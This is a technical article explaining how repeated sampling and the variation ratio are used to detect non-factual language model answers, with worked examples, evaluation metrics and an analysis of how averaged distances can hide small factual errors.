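# Detecting non-factual language model outputs by repeated sampling: the variation ratio and its limits

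## Repeated sampling and how an uncertainty score is judged

Large language models answer questions in fluent prose whether or not the content is true, so false answers can't be recognized from the prose alone. Repeated sampling is one way to look for them. A program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model writes, and measures how much the answers differ. The result is an uncertainty score, which should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no reference answer or outside source of facts, since the knowledge bases behind automatic fact-checkers are generally incomplete (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*).

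### How one model gives different answers

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the decoder, the part of the program that selects tokens, draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes new logits from the text including the chosen token, so a different draw early in an answer changes the probabilities of all later tokens.

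Temperature, written *T*, controls how random the draw is. The program divides each logit *z* by *T* before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of two tokens, "1932" with logit 2 and "1923" with logit 1. The table shows, at three temperatures, the probability of each token and the chance that two independent draws differ.

| Temperature | P("1932") | P("1923") | Chance that two draws differ |
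|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The logits are the same in every row. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, shows a similar effect in a four-token example, where the top token's probability falls from 0.869 at temperature 0.5 to 0.453 at temperature 2.

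At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Ten requests then give the same answer ten times. The distances between answers are all zero whether the answer is true or false, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

On real services, output can still vary slightly at temperature zero. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at this setting as "mostly deterministic". Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from an AI company, attributes the remaining variation to server load. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can alter which one the model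 picks. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), a blog post on that work, 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 distinct texts, which first diverged around token 103. This variation is a poor substitute for sampling because it depends on server load and a short answer may end before it appears.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested detectors at five sampling temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, fewer questions had samples that all meant the same thing, but the detectors did not consistently get better at separating hallucinations from correct answers. Some of the extra variety was unrelated to errors, and the best temperature depended on the dataset.

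### Why disagreement might reveal an error

A non-factual output asserts something false. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of twelve uncertainty measures, uses the term loosely, and each experiment substitutes a test that a computer can run. The test usually compares an answer to a question with a reference answer, and a translation with a reference translation. A summary can fail by stating something that its source document does not support. For programs, Huang and colleagues average two scores, one for whether the code runs and one for the share of test cases it passes.

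Repeated sampling can help detect invented details because they tend to vary more between samples than known facts do. If a bridge's opening year appeared many times in the training text, the model will likely assign nearly all the probability to one continuation of "the bridge opened in", and repeated draws will return the same year. If the year was rare or absent, many years would fit about equally well, so the model will still produce one, but a different one on the next draw.

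This tendency has exceptions in both directions. A model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong year, and every sample will then repeat the mistake. Samples can also differ when none of them is wrong. Researchers use two terms from statistics to describe the causes of variation. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that it arises when a model is given concepts that its training data covered thinly, and that better data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variability inherent in the task, such as when a question is vague or has many valid answers. A model asked several times to name a German river may answer the Rhine, the Elbe and the Main, and be right each time.

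An error detector should respond to epistemic uncertainty. Raw disagreement between samples mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and it also includes differences in wording, since the same fact can be stated in many ways. Much of the design of these scores aims to remove disagreement that doesn't come from epistemic uncertainty.

### The procedure in four steps

Most scores built on repeated sampling follow the same steps. Vashurin and colleagues describe drawing several outputs, comparing them and summarising the comparisons, and Xia and colleagues add a final decision step.

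1. **Draw samples.** The program sends the same prompt several times with the temperature above zero. Huang and colleagues took five samples at temperature 0.7. *BEACON* (2026), a recent hallucination detector, uses the same number and temperature for its comparison of meanings, next to one greedy answer that serves as the reference. Xia and colleagues took twenty samples at temperature 1.
2. **Compare them.** A distance function assigns a number to each pair of texts, usually from 0 for the same to 1 for wholly different. Five samples make ten pairs. Some methods instead compare each sample with the served answer, the one that the user would see, which takes five comparisons.
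3. **Reduce the comparisons to one number.** The variation ratio (VR) averages the distances between all pairs of samples, and its variant VRO averages the distances to the served answer. Semantic entropy works differently, by first sorting the samples into groups that share a meaning.
4. **Flag outputs above a threshold.** The system can then reply "I do not know" in place of the suspect answer, or pass the question to a person.

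Generating the samples takes almost all of the computation. Xia and colleagues note that even when a neural network compares the samples, it takes far less computation to run than the language model.

### Scores from a single answer

A cheaper family of scores looks at the token probabilities of one answer and draws no further samples. If the model gave probability *p* to a token that it wrote, the token's surprise is −log *p*: zero for a certain token, large for an unlikely one. Entropy describes the whole distribution at that position, including the tokens that the decoder passed over:

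$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

In the two-token example at temperature 1, with natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.31 if the decoder draws "1932" and 1.31 if it draws "1923". The entropy is 0.58 in both cases, close to the maximum of 0.69 for an even split. An answer has many tokens, so the program must combine their values. The four single-pass measures in Huang and colleagues' comparison are the maximum and average surprise and the maximum and average entropy over the tokens of a sentence. For texts of more than one sentence, they average each measure over the sentences.

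These measures respond to uncertainty about wording as readily as to uncertainty about facts. A position where "began" and "started" are equally likely has high entropy, though the choice doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. Averaging over tokens hides uncertainty about facts, because one uncertain year among forty confident tokens barely changes the mean.

The families also require different levels of access to the model. Surprise requires the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, and exact entropy requires the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. Vashurin and colleagues call such measures white-box. Basic repeated sampling is black-box because it requires only the text of the answers. Some services give partial access. The GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 interfaces returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, which is enough to approximate entropy.

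Some newer models restrict access to the temperature setting or token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and the request for token probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature for Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. A user of GPT-6 Astra therefore cannot compute the single-pass measures. Sending a question five times still works, but the provider decides how much randomness the answers contain.

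### Distance functions

The simplest distance, exact match, is 0 if two answers are the same string and 1 otherwise. It suits multiple-choice letters and very short answers, though it counts "1932" and "in 1932" as wholly different. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in one text also occur in the other, with a penalty for a text that is too short. ROUGE-L, from summarisation, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both BLEU and ROUGE-L measure similarity, so subtracting either score from 1 gives a distance.

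Other functions are meant to compare meaning. For embedding cosine distance, an encoder (a smaller neural network) turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Texts with similar content should have vectors that point in similar directions, even when the texts share few words. A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Xia and colleagues describe methods that use the probability of entailment as the similarity. The order of the two texts matters because a detailed sentence can entail a vague one without the reverse being true.

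CodeBLEU adapts BLEU to compare programs without running them. It counts shared tokens and adds credit for matching syntax and data flow (which variables feed into which).

### How to judge a score

To test an uncertainty score, an experimenter collects many outputs, computes each output's uncertainty *u*, and separately measures its quality *q*. A useful score is high where quality is low. Five outputs are enough to show how the usual metrics work.

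| Output | Uncertainty score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | No |
| B | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.4 | No |
| D | 0.3 | Yes |
| E | 0.1 | Yes |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points (*u*, *q*) lie to a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2\,\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a good uncertainty score has a correlation near −1 because uncertainty should rise as quality falls. If correct outputs have quality 1 and wrong ones 0, the correlation for the data in the table is −0.63. Huang and colleagues report their comparison in this form, so negative values in their results count in the measure's favor.

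AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. In the example, the two wrong outputs, A and C, and the three right ones, B, D and E, make six pairs. A scores above all three right outputs, and C scores above D and E but below B. The wrong output therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a score that ranks every wrong output above every right one gives 1.

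AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If A's score drops from 0.8 to 0.51, A still ranks first and the AUROC stays at 0.83, while the Pearson correlation weakens from −0.63 to −0.50. Dividing every score by ten, or rescaling the scores in any other way that keeps their order, also leaves the AUROC unchanged. Two different formulas therefore get the same AUROC if they rank the outputs the same way. A high AUROC also doesn't determine where to set the threshold. A threshold of 0.45 flags A and B in the table, but it would flag nothing if every score were divided by ten.

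AUROC also requires a verdict of right or wrong on every output. Translations and summaries come in degrees of quality, so the experimenter has to pick a cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that the choice has been "quite arbitrary in the literature", which makes results from different papers hard to compare. They prefer the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which accepts graded quality. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that convert sentences into graphs of their meaning, sets out the calculation. Sort the outputs by uncertainty, discard the most uncertain ones step by step, and record the average quality of what remains. The area under the resulting curve then goes into a ratio:

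$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{area}_{\text{score}}-\text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}}-\text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

Perfect rejection discards the worst outputs first and has a PRR of 1. Random rejection has a PRR of 0, and a negative PRR means that rejecting by the score is worse than random because it discards good outputs ahead of bad ones. In the table, the share of correct outputs starts at 0.60 and moves to 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 as A, B, C and D are discarded in turn. Perfect rejection would give 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, and random rejection would stay at 0.60 on average. If the mean of the five values is used as the area, the PRR is 0.75. Like AUROC, the PRR depends on the order of the scores but not on their size.

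Papers differ in how much of the curve they count. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) counts it only until half the outputs have been rejected, on the grounds that rejecting more is "typically impractical in real-world applications". In the five-output example, this leaves only the first three values and lowers the PRR from 0.75 to 0.39, even though the scores and answers are the same. PRRs from different papers are therefore comparable only if they cover the same part of the curve.

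## The variation ratio and why it can hide small disagreements

The variation ratio comes from statistics, where it describes how far a group is spread over categories that have no numerical order. Linton Freeman set it out in the textbook *Elementary Applied Statistics* (1965). If *N* cases fall into several categories and the most common one, the mode, holds *f* of them, the ratio is the share of cases outside the mode:

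$$v = 1-\frac{f}{N}$$

If 70 of 100 commuters take the bus, 20 cycle and 10 walk, the variation ratio is 0.3. It is zero when everyone does the same thing and, with *K* categories, reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/*K* when all are equally common. The ratio doesn't depend on how the remaining commuters are divided, so it would still be 0.3 if all 30 of them walked.

### Use in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns one label from a fixed list, and a trained network gives the same label every time it processes the same image. Engineers normally use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network, only during training, to stop the network from memorising its examples. If they leave it on afterwards, each pass runs through a slightly different network, so the labels can differ. In the Bayesian interpretation, each pass is an approximate draw from the range of networks that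 fit the training data.

Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, used the variation ratio to decide which images a person should label next. They wrote it in terms of probabilities:

$$v(x)=1-\max_y p(y\mid x)$$

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of label *y* for image *x*, averaged over the dropout passes. The network started with 20 labelled handwritten digits. In each of 100 rounds, the program picked the ten images with the highest scores, added their labels and retrained the network. Reaching a 5% error rate took 295 labelled images when the program chose by variation ratio, 355 when it chose by entropy and 835 when it chose at random. The experiment shows that the variation ratio finds images a network can learn from. Finding wrong answers is a different task, though both depend on locating uncertainty.

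A low variation ratio can mean that the dropout passes were too alike to disagree. Pop and Fulop (2018), in *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, found that a single network with dropout was overconfident about images unlike anything in its training data, even with 100 passes per image. They attribute this to the passes covering only one small region of the plausible networks, and they got better results by combining three networks trained from different random starting weights.

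### A version for the served answer

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, defined the two forms that later work on language models took over. Let *l₁*, …, *l_N* be the labels from *N* dropout passes, *l*\* the most common of them, and *l₀* the label that the network gives with dropout off. With #{…} for the number of passes that meet a condition, the definitions are:

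$$\text{VR}=1-\frac{\#\{k: l_k=l^*\}}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{VRO}=1-\frac{\#\{k: l_k=l_0\}}{N}$$

VR is Freeman's statistic applied to the labels. VRO, the variation ratio for the original prediction, replaces the most common label with the original label, which is the one the user would receive. VRO is never below VR, because no label occurs more often than the most common one. The two are equal when the original label is the most common or tied for most common.

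The difference matters for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier change its label. In an invented example, a network labels an altered image of an 8 as "3", but eight of ten passes with dropout on return "8". VR is 0.2, which suggests little disagreement, while VRO is 0.8 because eight passes contradict the label that the network gave. Zhang and colleagues compared five measures for telling altered inputs from ordinary ones, and the two best were VRO and the gap between the two highest label probabilities.

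Counting labels can also give a different result from averaging probabilities. If every pass assigns 0.51 to "dog" and 0.49 to "cat", every pass returns "dog" and the variation ratio from counting labels is 0, while the version in Gal and colleagues, which averages the probabilities, gives 0.49.

### From equal labels to distances

Both definitions depend on checking whether two outputs are the same, which rarely works outside classification. In *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted to measure uncertainty in systems that steer cars, track objects in video, recognise speech and hold a dialogue. Two passes of a steering network might return 12.1 and 12.3 degrees. If all *N* outputs differ, however slightly, the most common "category" has one member and the classical ratio is 1 − 1/*N*. With five passes, that is 0.8 for nearly every input,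 so the ratio can't separate easy inputs from hard ones.

Wang and colleagues replaced the check for equality with a distance function *d*. Writing *y₁*, …, *y_N* for the outputs and *y₀* for the original one, their definitions are:

$$\text{VR}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\bigl(1-d(y_i,y_j)\bigr)}{N-1}$$

$$\text{VRO}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-d(y_i,y_0)\bigr)$$

The quantity 1 − *d* is a similarity. VR takes each output in turn, averages its similarity to the others, averages the results and subtracts from 1. The definition leaves the weight *w* open. Huang and colleagues, who applied the formulas to language models, use identical weights in their worked example, and setting *w* = 1 makes the expressions much simpler. The ones cancel, which leaves:

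$$\text{VR}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i} d(y_i,y_j)\qquad\qquad \text{VRO}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(y_i,y_0)$$

These are the two averages from the four-step procedure, one over all pairs and the other over comparisons with the served answer. If the distance depends on the order of the two texts, as it does with entailment, the double sum averages the distances in both directions.

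The worked example has three samples and uses 1 − BLEU as the distance. Two of the three pairs are 0.31 apart and the third pair is identical, so VR is (0.31 + 0.31 + 0)/3, or about 0.21. Two samples are also 0.31 from the served answer and one matches it, so VRO is about 0.21 as well. With exact matching, the classical VR would be 0.33 and the classical VRO 0.67. The served answer agrees with the minority of the samples, but this can't be seen from the distance-based scores because they are equal.

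Huang and colleagues also changed the source of randomness when they applied the variation ratio to language models. Outside users can't turn on dropout in a commercial model, so the researchers sampled at a temperature above zero instead. Each dropout pass uses a different network, and each network may give high probability to a different answer. Temperature samples all come from one network with fixed weights, so their disagreement reflects the spread of a single probability distribution over texts. The Bayesian interpretation of dropout therefore doesn't apply to temperature sampling, even though the formula is the same.

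### The link to Rao's quadratic entropy

Measuring the spread of a distribution when some outcomes resemble each other more than others is an old problem in biology. A meadow with ten species of grass is less varied than one with ten unrelated plants, even if the counts match. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, argue that a realistic measure must include the differences between species as well as their abundances. Rao (1980), in *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, had defined such a measure as the average difference between two individuals drawn at random from a population. For *N* equally weighted samples it is:

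$$Q=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} d(y_i,y_j)$$

This measure, Rao's quadratic entropy, differs from VR only in its pairs. *Q* includes the *N* pairs in which a sample meets itself. Their distance is zero, so they add nothing to the sum but do enlarge the number by which it is divided. Hence:

$$\text{VR}=\frac{N}{N-1}\,Q$$

Converting *Q* to VR multiplies it by *N*/(*N* − 1), which is 1.25 for five samples. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion with 50 samples, where the factor is 50/49. The conversion doesn't change the ranking of questions if each has the same number of samples, but it does affect thresholds. On average, VR equals the expected distance between two fresh answers from the model, whatever the number of samples, whereas *Q* is too low by the factor (*N* − 1)/*N*. A threshold set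 with five samples therefore keeps its meaning better on VR than on *Q* when someone switches to twenty.

With cosine distance, *Q* has a geometric interpretation. If every vector has length 1 and ȳ is the average of the vectors, then, as Schaeffer and colleagues show:

$$Q = 1-\lVert\bar y\rVert^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert y_i-\bar y\rVert^2$$

This is the variance of the vectors, summed over all their dimensions. VR with cosine distance is the same variance divided by *N* − 1 instead of *N*, the usual correction for a small sample. It measures how far the answers scatter in the encoder's space and weights all directions equally, including any in which true and false answers might differ.

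*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) proposes the average pairwise cosine similarity of the responses, which equals 1 − VR. It presents this graded measure as a remedy for strict entailment tests, which can separate two correct answers because one is more general than the other. The measure is meant to keep such harmless differences small, but an encoder that does this may also place two similar sentences with different dates close together.

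Rao deliberately left the distance *d* open, writing that its choice "naturally depends" on the practical problem. For an error detector, the problem is whether two answers can both be true, but general-purpose distances such as embedding cosine distance measure overall resemblance.

### VR does not reduce to Freeman's statistic

One might expect the distance-based VR to return Freeman's ratio when *d* is 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others. It doesn't. In that case it gives the share of pairs that disagree, while *Q* becomes a standard index of diversity, the Gini–Simpson index. If category *c* holds *n_c* of the *N* samples:

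$$\text{VR}_{0/1}=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Ten samples make 45 pairs. If six samples give one answer and the other four give another, 6 × 4 = 24 pairs disagree. If those four instead each give a different answer, only the 15 pairs within the group of six agree, so the other 30 disagree.

| How ten samples divide | Freeman's ratio | Share of pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
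| 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The first two rows have the same Freeman's ratio but different pairwise scores. The two measures put the last two rows in opposite orders, since Freeman's ratio is higher for the even split and the pairwise score is higher for the scattered answers. Which order is better for detecting errors is an empirical question. If a guessing model tends to invent a new answer each time, as in the example of the bridge's opening year, the pairwise score is better.

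With a 0/1 distance, VRO reduces exactly to a count of the samples that differ from the served answer, as in Zhang and colleagues. A distance-based score that reduces to Freeman's ratio is also easy to construct. One such score calculates the mean distance from all *N* samples to each sample and takes the smallest mean. With 0/1 distances, the smallest mean belongs to a member of the largest group and equals 1 − *f*/*N*.

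### A wrong date and five paraphrases

The next example uses invented numbers to show how a small distance can hide an error. A bridge opened in 1923, and the model serves the answer "1932". Four of five samples repeat "The bridge opened in 1932", and the fifth has the same sentence with "1923". Suppose that the encoder puts the two sentences at a cosine distance of 0.02. Of the ten pairs, four contain the odd sample and six are identical, so:

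$$\text{VR}=\frac{4\times 0.02+6\times 0}{10}=0.4\times 0.02=0.008$$

The served answer to a second question, about a tunnel, is right. All five samples give the correct year, but the wording differs each time. The mean distance between the samples is 0.15, so VR is 0.15.

| Question | Served answer | VR with cosine distance | VR with a distance that depends only on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge: four samples with one year, one with another | Wrong | 0.008 | 0.4 |
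| Tunnel: one year in five wordings | Right | 0.15 | 0 |

The cosine version gives the right answer an uncertainty score almost twenty times as high as the wrong one's. These two answers are the only pair to compare, so the AUROC is 0. With a distance that is 1 for different years and 0 for equal years, regardless of wording, the same ten texts give the wrong answer a score of 0.4 and the right answer a score of 0, so the AUROC is 1.

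In practice the wording also varies on the question with the error. Let *a* be the mean distance due to wording, *φ* the share of pairs that disagree about the fact, and *δ* the extra distance that such a disagreement adds. If these contributions simply add up, then:

$$\text{VR}=a+\varphi\,\delta$$

A wrong answer scores above a right one, on whose facts all samples agree, only if:

$$\varphi\,\delta > a_{\text{right}}-a_{\text{wrong}}$$

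With *φ* = 0.4 and *δ* = 0.02, the left side is 0.008. The error still shows if the two questions have nearly the same amount of wording variation, but the order reverses if the right answer's wording varies more by over 0.008. If *δ* were 0.2, the error would still show with a gap of up to 0.08. The same encoder can therefore work on a dataset where the model always answers in one short sentence and fail on one where its style changes from question to question.

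### When the served answer is the odd one out

VRO depends on which answer was served, but VR does not. In the bridge example, one sample in five differs from the served answer if that answer is "1932", and four in five differ if it is "1923".

| Served answer | VR, year only | VRO, year only | VR, cosine | VRO, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932", as in four samples | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
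| "1923", as in one sample | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

The served answer can disagree with most of the samples even when the program generates it at temperature zero, because the most likely token at each step need not lead to the most likely fact. Suppose a model starts its answer in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at temperature 1. The first opening leads to "1923" and the other two lead to "1932". Greedy decoding follows the first opening and returns "1923", while 60% of samples give "1932".

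VRO helps when the majority tends to be right. In the bridge example the majority is wrong, so VRO gives a low score to the wrong answer, "1932", and a high one to the right answer, "1923". If the served answer is chosen at random from the five samples, the average VRO with the year-only distance is (4 × 0.2 + 0.8)/5 = 0.32, which equals Rao's *Q*, or four-fifths of VR. VRO adds information about which side of a disagreement the user received, but it doesn't improve the distances themselves. Under cosine distance, both of its values in the table are still far below the 0.15 for the correct paraphrases.

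### How small disagreements disappear

If one of *N* samples differs from the rest, it appears in *N* − 1 of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so averaging over pairs multiplies its distance from the others by 2/*N*, which is 0.4 for five samples and 0.1 for twenty. Taking more samples doesn't reduce an error's expected effect on the average, though, because the error also appears in more of them. If the model gives one year with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, the expected share of disagreeing pairs is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for any number of samples. But a smaller set of samples is more likely to miss the disagreement entirely. The probability that all samples give the same year is 0.33 for five samples and about 0.01 for twenty.

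**Dilution in long answers.** A wrong claim makes up a smaller share of a long answer than of a short one. Changing the year in the four-word answer "It opened in 1932" gives a ROUGE-L distance of 0.25, while the same change in a hundred-word answer gives 0.01.

An idealised encoder shows the same effect for cosine distance. Suppose that it represents a text by the average of its sentence vectors, and that the vectors of the *m* sentences are mutually perpendicular. If an altered fact moves one sentence by a cosine distance *δ*, the whole text moves by *δ*/*m*. If a change of wording moves every sentence by *a*, the whole text moves by *a*, because all *m* terms of the average change. With *δ* = 0.2, *a* = 0.02 and twenty sentences, the factual error moves the text by 0.01 and the rewording moves it by 0.02. The rewording therefore has twice the effect of the error on the whole text, even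 though the encoder is ten times as sensitive to the fact as to the wording within a sentence. Real encoders are more complicated, but the calculation shows that an encoder that works well on short sentences may not work well on long answers.

Rao's report contains a choice that bears directly on dilution. It describes individuals by their genes at several positions on a chromosome, much as one might describe a long answer by its separate claims. One difference function counts the positions at which two individuals differ. Another is all-or-nothing, so that a difference at any position makes the individuals different. For *m* independent positions with diversities *H₁*, …, *H_m*, the diversity under the all-or-nothing function is:

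$$H = 1-\prod_{r=1}^{m}(1-H_r)$$

If an answer has twenty claims, and one differs in 40% of pairs while the rest never vary, averaging over the claims gives 0.4/20 = 0.02, while the all-or-nothing function gives 0.4. The all-or-nothing function removes the dilution, but it also magnifies small variations. If each of the twenty claims independently differs in a harmless way in 5% of pairs, the average is 0.05 but the all-or-nothing score is 0.64. The function is a good choice only if the comparison of single claims is rarely mistaken.

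**Wording can change the score more than facts do.** Texts that answer the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, so their other differences, including factual ones, can change the distance between them only within a fairly narrow range. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to different open-ended prompts had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. When a language model labelled the ideas, cosine similarity predicted whether two responses shared an idea, with a median AUROC of 0.73 over 15 prompts. A different idea is a much larger change than a different digit in a date, so factual errors are probably harder for the measure to detect than different ideas.

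Their results also give VR values for a task where variation does not indicate error. They asked 15 models for 50 metaphors each on several topics. The mean similarity within a model was 0.854 for metaphors about time and 0.741 for metaphors about food, which correspond to VR values of 0.146 and 0.259. On factual tasks, extra detail can also produce variation that does not indicate error. Huang and colleagues describe five GPT-3.5 summaries of a news story about a fire in a park. All five contained the two key facts but added different background details, so the uncertainty score was high although the summary was reliable.

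### Small distances do no harm by themselves

Huang and colleagues give a different explanation for weak results on code. In samples from commercial models, the average cosine distance between programs was 0.009, against 0.374 for CodeBLEU, and they write that this gap "directly affects" how well VR and VRO work. The size of the numbers can't be the reason. Multiplying every distance by a positive constant *c* multiplies the average by the same constant:

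$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} c\,d(y_i,y_j)=c\,\text{VR}$$

Multiplying the cosine distances by 42 would bring their average up to about that of CodeBLEU, but it wouldn't improve detection. The programs would stay in the same order, so AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio wouldn't change. Neither would the Pearson correlation. Scale would matter only if the distances were so small that the computer's rounding erased the differences between them.

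The reported figures were 0.009 ± 0.010 for cosine distance and 0.374 ± 0.210 for CodeBLEU. If the second number in each is a standard deviation, the cosine distances varied more than the CodeBLEU values relative to their means, so the spread doesn't suggest that the cosine distances were all alike. That variation may have had little to do with whether the programs were correct, and an average distance can't reveal this problem.

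Distances that shrink unevenly can change the ranking. Dilution lowers the contribution of an error more in long answers than in short ones, so a dataset with both can be ranked incorrectly. Applying a nonlinear transformation to the distances before averaging them can also change the ranking. Suppose that on one question all ten pairs are 0.1 apart, while on another four pairs are 0.2 apart and six are identical. The VR values are 0.10 and 0.08. If the program squares each distance first, they become 0.010 and 0.016, which reverses the ranking even though squaring preserves the order of the individual distances. Squaring the finished VR scores would have left the ranking unchanged. A useful distance function therefore has to get the relative sizes of differences right as well as their order.

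### Which faults belong to which part

Changing one part of the formula at a time shows whether the mean or the distance function is at fault. In the bridge and tunnel example, if we keep the cosine distance but replace the mean with the largest distance between any two samples, the bridge scores 0.02 and the tunnel scores at least 0.15, because the largest of several numbers is never below their mean. The order is still wrong. If every pair of paraphrases is more than 0.02 apart, the median also fails, as does any other summary that lies between the smallest and largest distances. Keeping the mean but replacing the cosine distance with the year-only distance corrects the order. The distance function therefore causes the reversal. It also causes dilution, which happens when the function reduces two long texts to one number, before VR averages over samples.

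Averaging can hide a pattern in the distances. In the squaring example, ten pairs at 0.1 suggest five wordings of one answer, while four pairs at 0.2 and six at zero suggest four identical answers and one different one. The largest distance would separate these cases, but their means are close, and the case with the different answer has the lower mean. However, if the largest distance is used, a single odd sample sets the score. Even when a model answers a question correctly in 95% of its samples, a set of five contains at least one wrong answer 23% of the time. VR also ignores which answer was served, which VRO takes into account.

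If every sample repeats the same wrong year, no choice of distance or summary will reveal the error, because even the distance that compares only years is zero for every pair.

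## Other scores computed from the same samples

VR compares answers in pairs with a distance function and takes the mean of the results. Most competing scores change the distance function, the mean, or both, and need no further samples. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy and several competing scores start from the same matrix of entailment probabilities, so a program that has computed one of them can add the others with little extra computation.

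The bridge example shows how the scores differ. The bridge opened in 1923 and the served answer is again "The bridge opened in 1932", but the five samples now also vary in wording.

| Label | Text | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | "The bridge opened in 1932" | 2 |
| B | "It opened in 1932" | 2 |
| C | "The bridge opened in 1923" | 1 |

| Pair | ROUGE-L similarity | Entailment similarity |
|---|---|---|
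| A and B | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The ROUGE-L values are calculated from the wording of the texts. The entailment values are invented, and each is the average of entailment in both directions. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. ROUGE-L rates A as more similar to C, which gives a different year, than to B, which gives the same year but is worded differently.

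### Two scores that are VR under other names

Lexical similarity is the mean ROUGE-L similarity between samples. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses it as a baseline. Subtracting it from 1 gives VR with a distance based on ROUGE-L. For the five samples, lexical similarity is 0.72, so VR is 0.28.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, treat the samples as points in a network and the similarity *w_ij* as the strength of the link between two of them. The degree *D_i* of a sample is the sum of its similarities to all *N* samples, including itself. Their degree-matrix score is:

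$$U_{\text{Deg}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(N-D_i)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(1-w_{ij})$$

If every text has a similarity of 1 to itself, the degree-matrix score is Rao's *Q* with the distance 1 − *w*, and multiplying it by *N*/(*N* − 1) gives VR. With the entailment values, the degree-matrix score is 0.304 and VR is 0.38. A benchmark that lists both scores with the same similarity function and a fixed number of samples therefore tests the same method twice.

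Lin and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about a question from confidence in a particular answer. Their confidence score for a sample is *D_i*/*N*, which is 0.80 for each "1932" and 0.28 for "1923". If that sample is the served answer, VRO is 1 minus this score.

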